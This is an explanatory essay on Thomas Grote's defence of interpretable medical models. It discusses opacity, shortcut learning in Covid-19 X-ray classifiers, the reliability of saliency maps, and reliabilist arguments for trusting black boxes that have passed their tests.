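# Thomas Grote on interpretable and black-box models in healthcare

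## When does it matter that a medical model is opaque?

Researchers and hospitals use machine learning to estimate things that doctors would otherwise judge themselves, such as whether a mass on a scan is malignant or how likely a patient is to suffer kidney failure. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases. Most of the recent successes in medical imaging use deep neural networks, in which this function is so complicated that even the people who built the model cannot say how it turns a scan into a diagnosis. Philosophers call a model opaque when people cannot know how or why it produces its outputs. A model that is opaque even to experts is a black-box model.

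Thomas Grote is a philosopher of machine learning with a particular interest in medicine. He wrote *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) at the University of Tübingen and later moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg. Despite its sceptical title, the paper conditionally defends interpretable models. Grote argues that building models people can follow is the most promising way to deal with opacity in medicine, provided that "interpretable" covers more than very simple models. He grants that the clinical benefit still needs proof.

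### Kinds and causes of opacity

A deep network might use a hospital patient's record, including blood tests and past diagnoses, to estimate the probability of acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things a person might not know about such a system. Functional opacity is ignorance of the rules by which the network turns any record into a probability. Structural opacity is ignorance of how the program's code carries out those rules. Run opacity is ignorance of how the network arrived at a particular result, such as 80%, when it ran on one patient's data on one hospital's machine.

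Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Creel points out that in a small enough network, an engineer could trace how every artificial neuron responds to a new input and so predict the output. The engineer would still not know why the network classifies correctly, or how much each neuron contributes to the result.

Grote works with functional and run opacity, and equates them with machine learning's distinction between global explanations (of the whole model) and local ones (of a single output). This somewhat narrows Creel's notion of a run, which includes the hardware and the history of the input data. On her view, a blood value that a nurse entered in the wrong unit would count, even if someone could explain perfectly how the network weighted it.

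Grote lists the number of parameters first among the causes of opacity. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and he speaks of billions of them. The functions are also non-linear, so the same rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, may add a lot to one patient's estimated risk and hardly anything to another's. Developers usually build in no medical knowledge, so no part of the network has to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. Theory gives little help, because when Grote wrote, mathematicians had no widely accepted explanation of how deep networks can effectively memorise their training cases and still do well on new ones.

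### Why single out models?

Doctors prescribe some drugs whose action nobody fully understands, and few clinicians could explain how an ultrasound machine or a CT scanner produces its picture. Grote accepts that clinical medicine works reasonably well despite this, which raises the question of why a model's opacity should be any worse.

His answer is pragmatist: opacity is a problem where it blocks a purpose, and anyone who complains of it should say which purpose, and whose. On this view there is nothing wrong with opacity as such, and a model could be a black box quite harmlessly. The view also puts a burden on Grote. He has to show that opacity gets in the way of something that matters in medicine, and that drugs and scanners do not raise the same difficulty. (Part of his reply on drugs is that their trial results carry over to new hospitals better than a model's results do.)

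Grote names two purposes, generalizability and good decision-making by clinician and machine together. Generalizability is how well a model's performance carries over from its training and test data to new hospitals and patients. He does not think the list is complete, and also mentions fair triage and the patient's role in choosing a treatment. But he thinks patients should get general information about how the model works from their doctor or a consent form, because interpreting an explanation of each output would burden them too much.

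### Will the model work elsewhere?

Developers train a model by searching for the function that predicts an outcome from a set of inputs with the smallest error, using cases drawn from some joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. They then test the function on cases not used in training. If those cases come from the same distribution, a good score is weak evidence that the function will predict well at a hospital where the distribution is different.

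A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Grote's examples are a hospital that labels its data differently, serves other kinds of patients or uses another camera. Data can also shift over time. In the New York data behind *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating*, 21.0% of first-wave patients died within 28 days, against 10.1% in the second wave a few months later. Distribution shift can affect any statistical model, but Grote thinks deep networks are especially vulnerable because they use so many variables.

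Shortcut learning is a more specific fault, in which the model predicts from features that merely happen to be associated with the answer in the training data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin cites a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. Staff tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word is associated with disease. The association also holds in test images from the same hospital, so the shortcut improves the test score, but it stops working at a hospital that prints no such label. Grote's own example is a group of Covid-19 X-ray models that relied on features such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders.

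Grote holds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalize well. It is not necessary because developers could in principle train a black box on data so large and varied that it would rarely be used on cases unlike its training data, or they could remove misleading features from the data beforehand. He doubts that either would be enough alone in medicine, where privacy rules keep data sets small and there are too many potentially misleading features to remove.

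Grote says less about why transparency is not sufficient, but a model from the pandemic illustrates the point. *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* describes a simple decision rule derived from the blood samples of 485 patients in the Wuhan region. The rule uses lactic dehydrogenase (LDH, a sign of tissue damage), lymphocytes and C-reactive protein. It predicted death or survival more than ten days ahead with over 90% accuracy, and the weight it gave to LDH agreed with existing medical knowledge. Yet *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* reports that the model failed to validate in Dutch patients. The same paper presents a new model that uses those three measurements plus age and gender. Its AUROC was 0.91 in the patients it was built on and 0.60 in another group.

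AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a score of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. To draw the curve, one moves the threshold for calling a case positive through all its values, and plots the share of true positives that the model catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. The area underneath equals a probability (with ties counting half):

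AUROC = P(a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking, so 0.60 is poor, and with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.75 the researchers could not rule out chance. (Grote's footnote on the measure mistakenly says that a strong classifier combines a high true positive rate with a high false positive rate, and calls the latter specificity. The false positive rate should be low, and specificity is one minus that rate.) AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Doubling every patient's predicted risk of death would leave it unchanged, so if death rates halved between two waves, a model's predictions could become twice too high without affecting its AUROC.

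This shows that people can read a rule, find it medically sensible and still be wrong about where it will work. A black box might have done no better on the Dutch patients.

Grote's wording of this first purpose shifts. In the abstract and where he introduces it, he writes of "ensuring" generalizability, which means making the model work in the next hospital. Later, including in the conclusion, he writes of "evaluating" it, which means finding out whether the model will work there. Seeing inside a model helps much more directly with evaluation. A developer who discovers that a printed word drives the output knows that the test score is misleading, but she still has to collect better data or retrain the model. Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. That concession fits well with his case if the purpose is evaluation, but weakens it considerably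 if the purpose is to ensure performance.

### Working with a model

The second purpose concerns the doctor who receives the output, and who still makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment with the patient. Grote separates peer models, which are roughly as accurate as the clinician, from superior models, which are far more accurate. A system that acts as a second reader of mammograms is a peer. Models that forecast kidney failure or the progress of macular degeneration, an eye disease, are superior because they combine more variables than a person could.

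Whether the model is the doctor's peer or her superior, she has to know when to overrule it. If they are peers and disagree, their track records give her no reason to favor either, so she needs to know what the output is based on. If the model is superior, she would do best on average by always deferring to it. But it will sometimes be wrong, perhaps about a rare disease, and she can hardly identify those cases without knowing whether the factors behind the output make medical sense. Grote also sees a moral problem, because a doctor who treats a patient based on a prediction without knowing what produced it may be failing in due diligence.

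Opacity may also matter for the training of junior doctors. In *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, an article for general readers, Grote (2021) described studies in which novices in particular adopted the algorithm's diagnosis even when their own differed. He worried that this habit would make it harder for them to become experts. He also proposed a demanding test for explanations: they succeed if doctors who use them together with the algorithm diagnose better than either doctor or algorithm alone.

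The evidence on deference shows that faulty outputs mislead clinicians, but not that opacity is to blame, so it supports Grote's case less firmly than it may seem to. Testing the effect of opacity would require giving doctors the same faulty output with and without the factors behind it. A tired junior doctor might defer to a fully interpretable model too. Grote acknowledges that doctors are short of time and that a remedy that adds to their mental load could do harm.

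### What makes a model interpretable

Grote compares three remedies. Post hoc explanation leaves the black box as it is and uses a separate method, after training, to explain its outputs. For scans, that method is usually a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced an output. Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alex John London defends, bases trust in a model on evidence that it performs reliably, whether or not anyone can explain it. Interpretability by design constrains a model while it is being built so that people can follow how inputs lead to outputs. The dispute remains open, and *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) still finds no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation in medical AI.

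Rudin, who made interpretability by design popular, thinks there can be no all-purpose definition of it, since what counts as readable varies from field to field. Interpretable models usually have some constraint on their form, and she lists several. Monotonicity means that the output can only go up as a given input goes up. Additivity means that each input makes a separate contribution and the model sums them. Sparsity means that the model uses few inputs, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Other constraints come from what is known about causes or physics in the field. Grote adds the condition that someone with the right background who makes a reasonable effort should be able to grasp how the inputs relate to the output.

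A small decision tree is the standard example. It consists of yes-or-no questions, each answer leading to a further question or to a prediction. A tree for the Covid-19 patients might begin with whether LDH exceeds some threshold and, if it does not, go on to C-reactive protein. To keep such a model small, Rudin proposes choosing the one that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

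where size could be the number of end points in the tree and λ is the price of each. If λ is 0.01, an extra end point has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best tree under this rule is a hard computational problem, which is one reason why interpretable models can take more work than black boxes.

Simplicity turns out to be less simple than this suggests. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what people actually understand when they understand such models, and finds two quite different things. A linear model has the form

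f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

and each weight w gives the effect of one more unit of its input. That effect is the same everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A decision tree allows no such inference. It cuts the patients into groups and gives each group its own prediction, and what the reader grasps is the scheme of division. The tree has to be small, too, because one that grows without limit can fit any finite data set perfectly, and nobody could follow it.

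Räz concludes that interpretability comes in degrees. A model becomes less interpretable as it gets larger, takes more inputs, becomes more non-linear, and has more complex interactions between inputs. Deep networks rate poorly on all four. By interpretability he explicitly means understanding the model itself, and he leaves aside whether the model is right about the world. The Wuhan rule would therefore rate well, regardless of how it performed on the Dutch patients.

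Grote distinguishes simple models such as regressions and decision trees, which are strongly interpretable, from hybrids, which are deep networks with interpretable parts built in and are moderately interpretable. His main example is a hybrid model for mammography. He doubts that simple models can replace deep networks that do extremely well at a clinical task, so he mostly defends hybrids.

Grote also asks whether the line between interpretable and opaque models is gradual or categorical, and answers that hybrid models support "the latter". This looks like a slip, because a deep network with some readable parts is what one would expect if the line were gradual. Rudin also describes a spectrum, from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. If the line is gradual, calling a hybrid "interpretable" doesn't establish how much of it a clinician can follow, or whether the part she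 can follow determines the output.

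## Chest X-rays and heatmaps: explanations added after training

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Grote takes his example of shortcut learning from an audit of such models, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way as the published ones and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

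Developers had usually taken their Covid-positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so a model could use any visible difference between the sources as a shortcut to the answer. DeGrave and colleagues built their first data set the same way, combining 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital with 408 images from an online collection, many of them cut from figures in scientific papers. For a second data set, they took both positive and negative X-rays from the region around Valencia in Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts.

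A network trained on the first set had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that set and 0.76 on images from the second. In the opposite direction, DeGrave and colleagues found a drop from 0.995 to 0.70. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance in one case and 60% in the other. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did no better on outside data. (The regression used 1,024 features extracted by a deep network, so it was simple without being interpretable, and its failure says little about the remedy Grote prefers.)

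### What the heatmaps revealed

The researchers computed saliency maps to find out what the networks relied on. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows left over from publication, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to look for Covid-19.

The researchers then tested these suspicions by editing X-rays. When they replaced the side marker on a Covid-negative image with one from a positive image, the network's estimated probability of Covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the estimate more than the marker had. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up into the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images. This raised the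 estimate several hundredfold, to just under 1%.

Some shortcuts still worked at new hospitals. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both data sets, so part of the remaining 0.76 may also have come from shortcuts that a test at a second hospital would not have exposed. Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the network's design had limited impact on the problem, while collecting better data had a sizable one.

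### How to compute a saliency map

A saliency map gives every pixel a number. The most basic method uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's output S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For a toy model with two pixels and the output S = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient map is (3, 1). In a deep network, the gradient can be misleading where the output has levelled off. If the network's confidence is already near its maximum, a small change to any pixel barely changes the output, even if that pixel helped produce the high confidence.

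Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, starts from a neutral baseline image x̄ and turns it gradually into the real image x:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the way from x̄ to x

With a baseline of zeros and an image where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the toy model's pixels score 3 and 2, which add up to its whole output of 5. DeGrave and colleagues used a variant that averages over many baselines, and they chose Covid-negative X-rays from the training data as the baselines. Their maps therefore highlight what distinguishes an X-ray from typical Covid-negative ones.

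Grad-CAM, another popular method, takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, so it produces blurry patches instead of scores for single pixels.

### Explaining a prediction from a health record

For a model that uses health records, the explanation is usually a list or chart of variables. Grote imagines a patient in intensive care whom a black-box model rates at high risk of kidney failure. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes small changes to her record, collects the model's outputs, and fits a second, simple model that approximates them for records close to hers. In Grote's simplified example, the explanation lists advanced age at 25%, high blood pressure at 20%, and high creatinine at 15%, among other variables.

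SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from the average prediction and divides up the patient's departure from it:

patient's predicted risk = average predicted risk + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ is the contribution of one variable, averaged over all the orders in which one could add the variables. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give the example of a patient with a 15% risk where the average is 10%. Age might add two percentage points, blood pressure might add four, and current medication might subtract one. They warn that these numbers describe associations the model has learned, which need not be causal, and that they can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary.

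A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if an input were different. A doctor might learn that the model would have rated the kidney patient as low risk if her creatinine had been lower by a certain amount. Creatinine builds up when the kidneys work badly, and lowering it would not necessarily protect them, although the explanation is easy to mistake for medical advice to do so.

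### One case at a time

Grote understands why saliency maps appeal to doctors, who rely on years of perceptual training to make diagnoses from images. His first objection is that a map explains a single output, whereas judging whether a model will generalize requires knowing how the whole model works, including which variables it uses and how they interact. He accepts that maps can expose glaring shortcuts, and that grouping many maps could somewhat reduce functional opacity. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar by hand, sorting 100 random X-rays from each data set by whether the map highlighted a side marker. This was easier because a printed letter is obviously irrelevant to the disease.

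Irrelevant information is often much harder to identify in health records. Grote's example is the model that Nenad Tomašev and colleagues built in 2019 to predict acute kidney injury. They checked whether it could also predict related quantities, such as known biomarkers of the condition, and set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed. Grote thinks these checks are useful, but that a model with so many inputs could pass them and still fail elsewhere.

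He also points out that medical knowledge is incomplete. Suppose that removing one blood value greatly changes the predicted risk, and nobody knows whether that value has anything to do with kidney injury. The developers may have found a new risk factor, or only a habit of the doctors who order the test. This seriously limits any inspection of a model from the inside, and it applies equally to a decision tree with an unfamiliar variable.

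### Does the map depend on the model?

A more basic worry is that a heatmap might look sensible but have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so it could only guess on new images. If a saliency method produces much the same heatmap after either change, the heatmap cannot explain what the original network had learned.

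Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized the weights of a network that classified photographs, the method's map still showed the shape of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The shape remains visible because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

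Grote reports that the maps often stayed the same despite changes to the model's "architecture/data", but the researchers kept the architecture fixed and changed the weights and labels. He also suggests that saliency maps may use shortcut learning, but guided backpropagation is a fixed calculation that involves no learning. The result is better read as a warning about particular methods, which developers can test before relying on them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this reading, since every method in its experiments that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

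According to Grote, a later study replicated the finding for medical diagnosis. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays, using one data set for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. They checked whether the maps marked the diseased area, whether they changed when the network's weights were randomized, and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one of these tests. Even if the general warning stands, "replicated" is too strong, because the researchers did not shuffle labels and guided backpropagation passed their version of the weight test on both data sets.

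The maps were also poor at locating disease. For collapsed lungs, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.404 for a network trained specifically to outline the abnormality. Using the same average outline for every patient scored 0.142, which was as good as or better than most of the maps. XRAI's maps matched the disease best, but they failed the weight test, so they were not the ones most clearly tied to the model.

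DeGrave and colleagues object that a poor location score is ambiguous. If a network ignores the lungs and relies on a text marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker and score badly. To check their own maps, they masked the 10% of pixels that the maps rated most important in 100 X-rays. This changed the network's output far more than masking random pixels did. Their objection doesn't affect the failed weight tests, but it weakens the case for judging a heatmap by whether it highlights the lesion.

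### What a doctor can do with a heatmap

A faithful map directs a clinician's attention to a region but doesn't identify what is there. Grote argues that if the highlighted region contains a shadow that could be a tumour or a scar, the map doesn't help her tell which it is. If the map highlights a region that plays no part in ordinary diagnosis, she has to decide whether the model has picked up an artefact or a meaningful pattern that doctors have missed. The explanation may then leave her less certain than the prediction alone would have.

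Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* but largely concede this point for images. A single pixel has no meaning, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure that the network has recognised one. They think health records are different, because a glucose level or body mass index already has a clear meaning for the doctor. Grote's objection is weaker against a SHAP chart for the kidney patient than against a heatmap of her scan.

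Developers could combine several kinds of explanation to make up for the gaps in each, but Grote doubts that clinicians could take them all in. He cites research in which people had trouble spotting glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they were shown too much information. This finding is also a problem for the remedy Grote himself prefers.

### From bad explanations to interpretable models

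Rudin's first argument for interpretable models builds on such failures. She argues that post hoc explanations are often unfaithful to the black box and can mislead the people who depend on them. She concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build a model that needs no separate explanation.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that we should expect some unfaithfulness, because a simple model that stands in for a black box cannot match it perfectly. If it did, the two would not differ. This argument applies most directly to methods like LIME. A gradient is an exact property of the network itself, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image, and people can easily read too much into it.

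Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They add that changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, and that a deceptively simple explanation can make doctors overconfident. Grote's introduction cites them alongside Rudin as advocates of models that are interpretable by design.

That is only partly right. They mainly recommend that regulators focus on safety and effectiveness, including how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and rely more on clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. For a network that detects irregular heart rhythms, they think accuracy matters a lot and understanding matters less. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs, which many physicians trust because of regulatory approval, without knowing the details of the trials. They also warn that requiring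 interpretability would mean giving up deep learning.

They do recommend interpretable models where fairness is at stake. If a system used predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy so that everyone could see the rules in advance. But for ordinary diagnosis, their position is much closer to reliabilism. Grote's later summary, which mentions their emphasis on effectiveness and safety, describes them better than his introduction does. Their paper also points to an option that Rudin's first argument overlooks. If explanations mislead, one could drop them and test the black box properly instead of switching to an interpretable model.

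Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but argue that they could help developers discard an implausible model before starting a slow and expensive trial. They would respond to the misuse of explanations by training users better. In their view, misuse is no more a reason to give up on explanations than researchers' well-documented misuse of p-values is a reason to abandon significance testing. They do agree with Rudin that developers should use a simple transparent model whenever possible.

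The Covid-19 audit is good evidence for their view of development. The heatmaps highlighted text markers and shoulders, and the researchers could then confirm the problem by experiment. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap can't swap markers between X-rays to check whether the map is right. The case for giving explanations to developers is therefore considerably stronger than for giving them to clinicians.

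### Trials with clinicians

Whether explanations help clinicians is an empirical question, and in 2023 Grote knew of no study that had tested it with medical professionals in realistic clinical settings. The closest evidence he had was a 2020 study by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, in which saliency maps helped medical students notice cues they would otherwise have missed. That study did not show whether explanations reduce diagnostic errors. Arun and colleagues mention another experiment in which clinicians who saw saliency maps did no better than those who saw only the model's prediction. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from 2026, still found far more work on explanation methods than on clinical trust.

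Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, ran an online experiment with 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten images at a time. They first worked without help, then with four versions of an AI system, always in the same order. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added a probability for each diagnosis, the third also marked the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth marked areas of high and low confidence.

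With the bare diagnosis, the clinicians were right about 74% of the time, more often than when unaided. Adding probabilities made no detectable difference. Marking the tumour's location lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points compared with the bare diagnosis, and the version with confidence areas lowered it by 6.8. That version also took longer to use, and the clinicians found it harder to understand. None of the additions significantly changed how much they trusted the system.

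The AI had been right 81% of the time on its own data set. If it was equally accurate on the images in the experiment, the clinicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. None of the four versions would then have met the standard Grote proposed in 2021, that doctor and algorithm together should do better than either alone.

The drop in accuracy is a reason for caution about explanations, but the study's design makes its cause uncertain. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have contributed. The location marks also came from a network built to outline tumours, separate from the one that classified the images. They showed where a tumour seemed to be, which need not be what determined the diagnosis, so unlike a saliency map they were not an attempt to explain the opaque classifier's output. And the clinicians were judging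 isolated images on a website, with no patients to treat, which is far from the realistic setting Grote had in mind.

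## Eye screening in Thailand: trusting a tested black box

If explanations can mislead doctors, hospitals could do without them and trust a black box because it has passed its tests. Whether that trust is justified depends heavily on where the tests took place. Grote's cautionary example comes from Thailand, where Google Health tested a deep-learning system for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early.

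Thailand has around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that can take ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google's system was over 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. Grote writes that the system had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training.

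For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality, but the nurses often worked fast and in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. The system also processed images in the cloud, and one nurse described a morning when a slow connection allowed only ten screenings in the first two hours.

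Grote, who mentions only "a hospital", uses this episode to show how badly a model's performance can suffer in a new setting. The example is slightly odd for his purpose. A system that declines to grade a dark photograph has not misdiagnosed anyone, and nobody had to look inside the network to find out what was wrong. A decision tree that accepted only clear photographs would have sent the same patients away. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team fixed the problem by changing the protocol rather than the model, so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records. Previously, every such patient had been referred automatically.

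### Accuracy in the clinic

Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system produced its results immediately, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a precaution. A separate panel of specialists made the reference diagnoses.

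The system caught 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease (its sensitivity), compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. It correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without such disease (its specificity), compared with 95.5% for the specialists. So the system did at least as well as the specialists under ordinary clinic conditions, and the main harm Beede and colleagues had observed was that patients had difficulty getting a result. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study.

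The study measured diagnoses rather than eyesight, and it was not a randomised trial. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that some expected advantages remained unproven, such as patients being more likely to follow up a referral they receive immediately. They add that a correct referral does little good if the patient cannot get specialist care.

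In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the same system after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. They used 4,537 randomly sampled images on which three American ophthalmologists had reached a consensus. Among gradable images, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative disease. It rated the four cases it missed as moderate, which was enough for a referral.

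But the system still called 20.9% of the images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. For patients over 60, the system's figure was 32.5%. Sensitivity and specificity exclude patients whose images were ungradable, so judging the system by its accuracy alone overlooks much of its effect on older patients. Its diagnoses remained accurate when it was used in another country, but it had trouble with poor photographs in both.

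### London's argument from drugs

The case for trusting such a system without an explanation comes mainly from London, who set it out in 2019. He starts from the ordinary expectation that experts can explain their judgements. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear a load, because engineers understand the relevant causes well. London thinks doctors rarely have that kind of understanding. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of lithium treatment it is still uncertain why the drug stabilises mood.

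He then argues that treatments based on plausible explanations have often harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually refuted this theory. Researchers also had reasons to expect that high doses of vitamins would protect people, but in one trial, participants at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely than the control group to develop cancer and to die.

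Randomised trials can establish that a treatment works without settling why. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, severity of disease and everything else that might affect the outcome, so researchers can estimate

average effect = average outcome with the treatment − average outcome without it

This calculation does not refer to any mechanism. Grote places London in the tradition of evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials above other clinical studies, puts expert opinion at the bottom, and gives laboratory evidence about mechanisms a minor role.

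London then compares models with doctors. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often relies on associations she could not fully explain, and another doctor might reach a different conclusion from the same facts. Demanding more of software would be a double standard, especially as its accuracy is easier to measure and improve. A less accurate model means missed diagnoses or needless tests for some patients. London considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for these harms.

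He also thinks that readable models have their own risk, because people mistake the associations in them for causes. His example is a neural network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network was right about what happens to asthmatic patients under normal care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for a different task, such as deciding who needs intensive care.

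This reply is correct about the prediction, but the example is a bigger problem for London than he acknowledges. A test on past patients would have confirmed that the network was accurate. Someone had to notice that the network handled asthma oddly to realise that it would be dangerous for triage. A prospective trial of the network as a triage tool could also have revealed the danger, but some asthmatic patients might have been harmed in the process.

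London wants developers to validate a model on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, and to find the conditions under which it becomes inaccurate. He also wants prospective trials before deployment that compare the model with standard care on clinically important outcomes, and audits that continue once it is in use. Actual practice is often laxer. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) cites analyses showing that American regulators have cleared many devices based on retrospective data from a single site. London's argument does not support trusting a black box on that kind of evidence.

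### Do drug trials travel better?

Grote's main objection to London is that drugs and models differ in how well trial results carry over. He writes that if a drug trial included enough people from all the relevant groups, researchers often claim that the effect will be the same size outside the trial. But a model may fail at another hospital in the same city because of a distribution shift.

In a footnote, however, Grote concedes that philosophers of science dispute how far anyone can extrapolate from randomised trials. That makes the contrast a matter of degree. London had already acknowledged in his paper that patients in the clinic often differ from those in drug trials, and that doctors have to make adjustments without validated evidence.

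There is still some reason to expect models to transfer to new hospitals less well than drugs do. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model relies on data from a camera, a laboratory or a records system, and these vary. A model can therefore perform worse in a new hospital even if the patients there are just like those in the old one. But this is a reason to test models in more places and for longer, which London recommends anyway.

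Grote needs a further premise to argue from this to transparency, and he comes close to supplying one when he discusses audits of algorithms. He says that so many things can cause a model to fail that it is unclear how much assurance testing can realistically provide. If so, looking inside the model could expose a weakness before the model reaches a hospital where that weakness matters. This is plausible for shortcuts such as relying on text markers on X-rays. But it would have been little help in the Thai clinics, because the lighting and the internet connection were not part of the model.

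### Four indicators of reliability

Other reliabilists say more about what should count as evidence. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend "computational reliabilism", a view that Durán and a colleague had developed for computer simulations. They imagine a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing its results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal definition contrasts a reliable system with one that has merely been lucky so far:

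P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results were luck)

Durán and Jongsma list four indicators that a system is reliable:

- Verification and validation: developers compare its output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they investigate whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor idealisation.
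- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge: specialists evaluate and approve what the system does.

Grote thinks these are the right things to look at but finds the account too vague to apply. Nobody has worked out what each condition requires of a medical model, or how accurate and robust the model has to be. He also thinks the formal definition is too weak, because a model that only slightly improves on a poor predecessor would count as reliable. On his reading, a model that is right 55% of the time might qualify if the alternative is right 50% of the time. The definition is perhaps better understood as separating a sound track record from a lucky one, but even then it gives a hospital no way to tell which kind its model has.

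Durán and Jongsma are closer to Grote on transparency than the label "reliabilist" suggests. They argue that using a second algorithm to explain the first doesn't solve the problem, since people then need a reason to trust the second. This is a serious problem for methods like LIME, but not for a small decision tree, which needs no second algorithm. Their case against interpretable models consists mostly of asking whether these would defeat the purpose of having AI. They also propose transparency as an additional indicator of reliability, and at one point call it necessary, although their abstract describes an account that does not require it.

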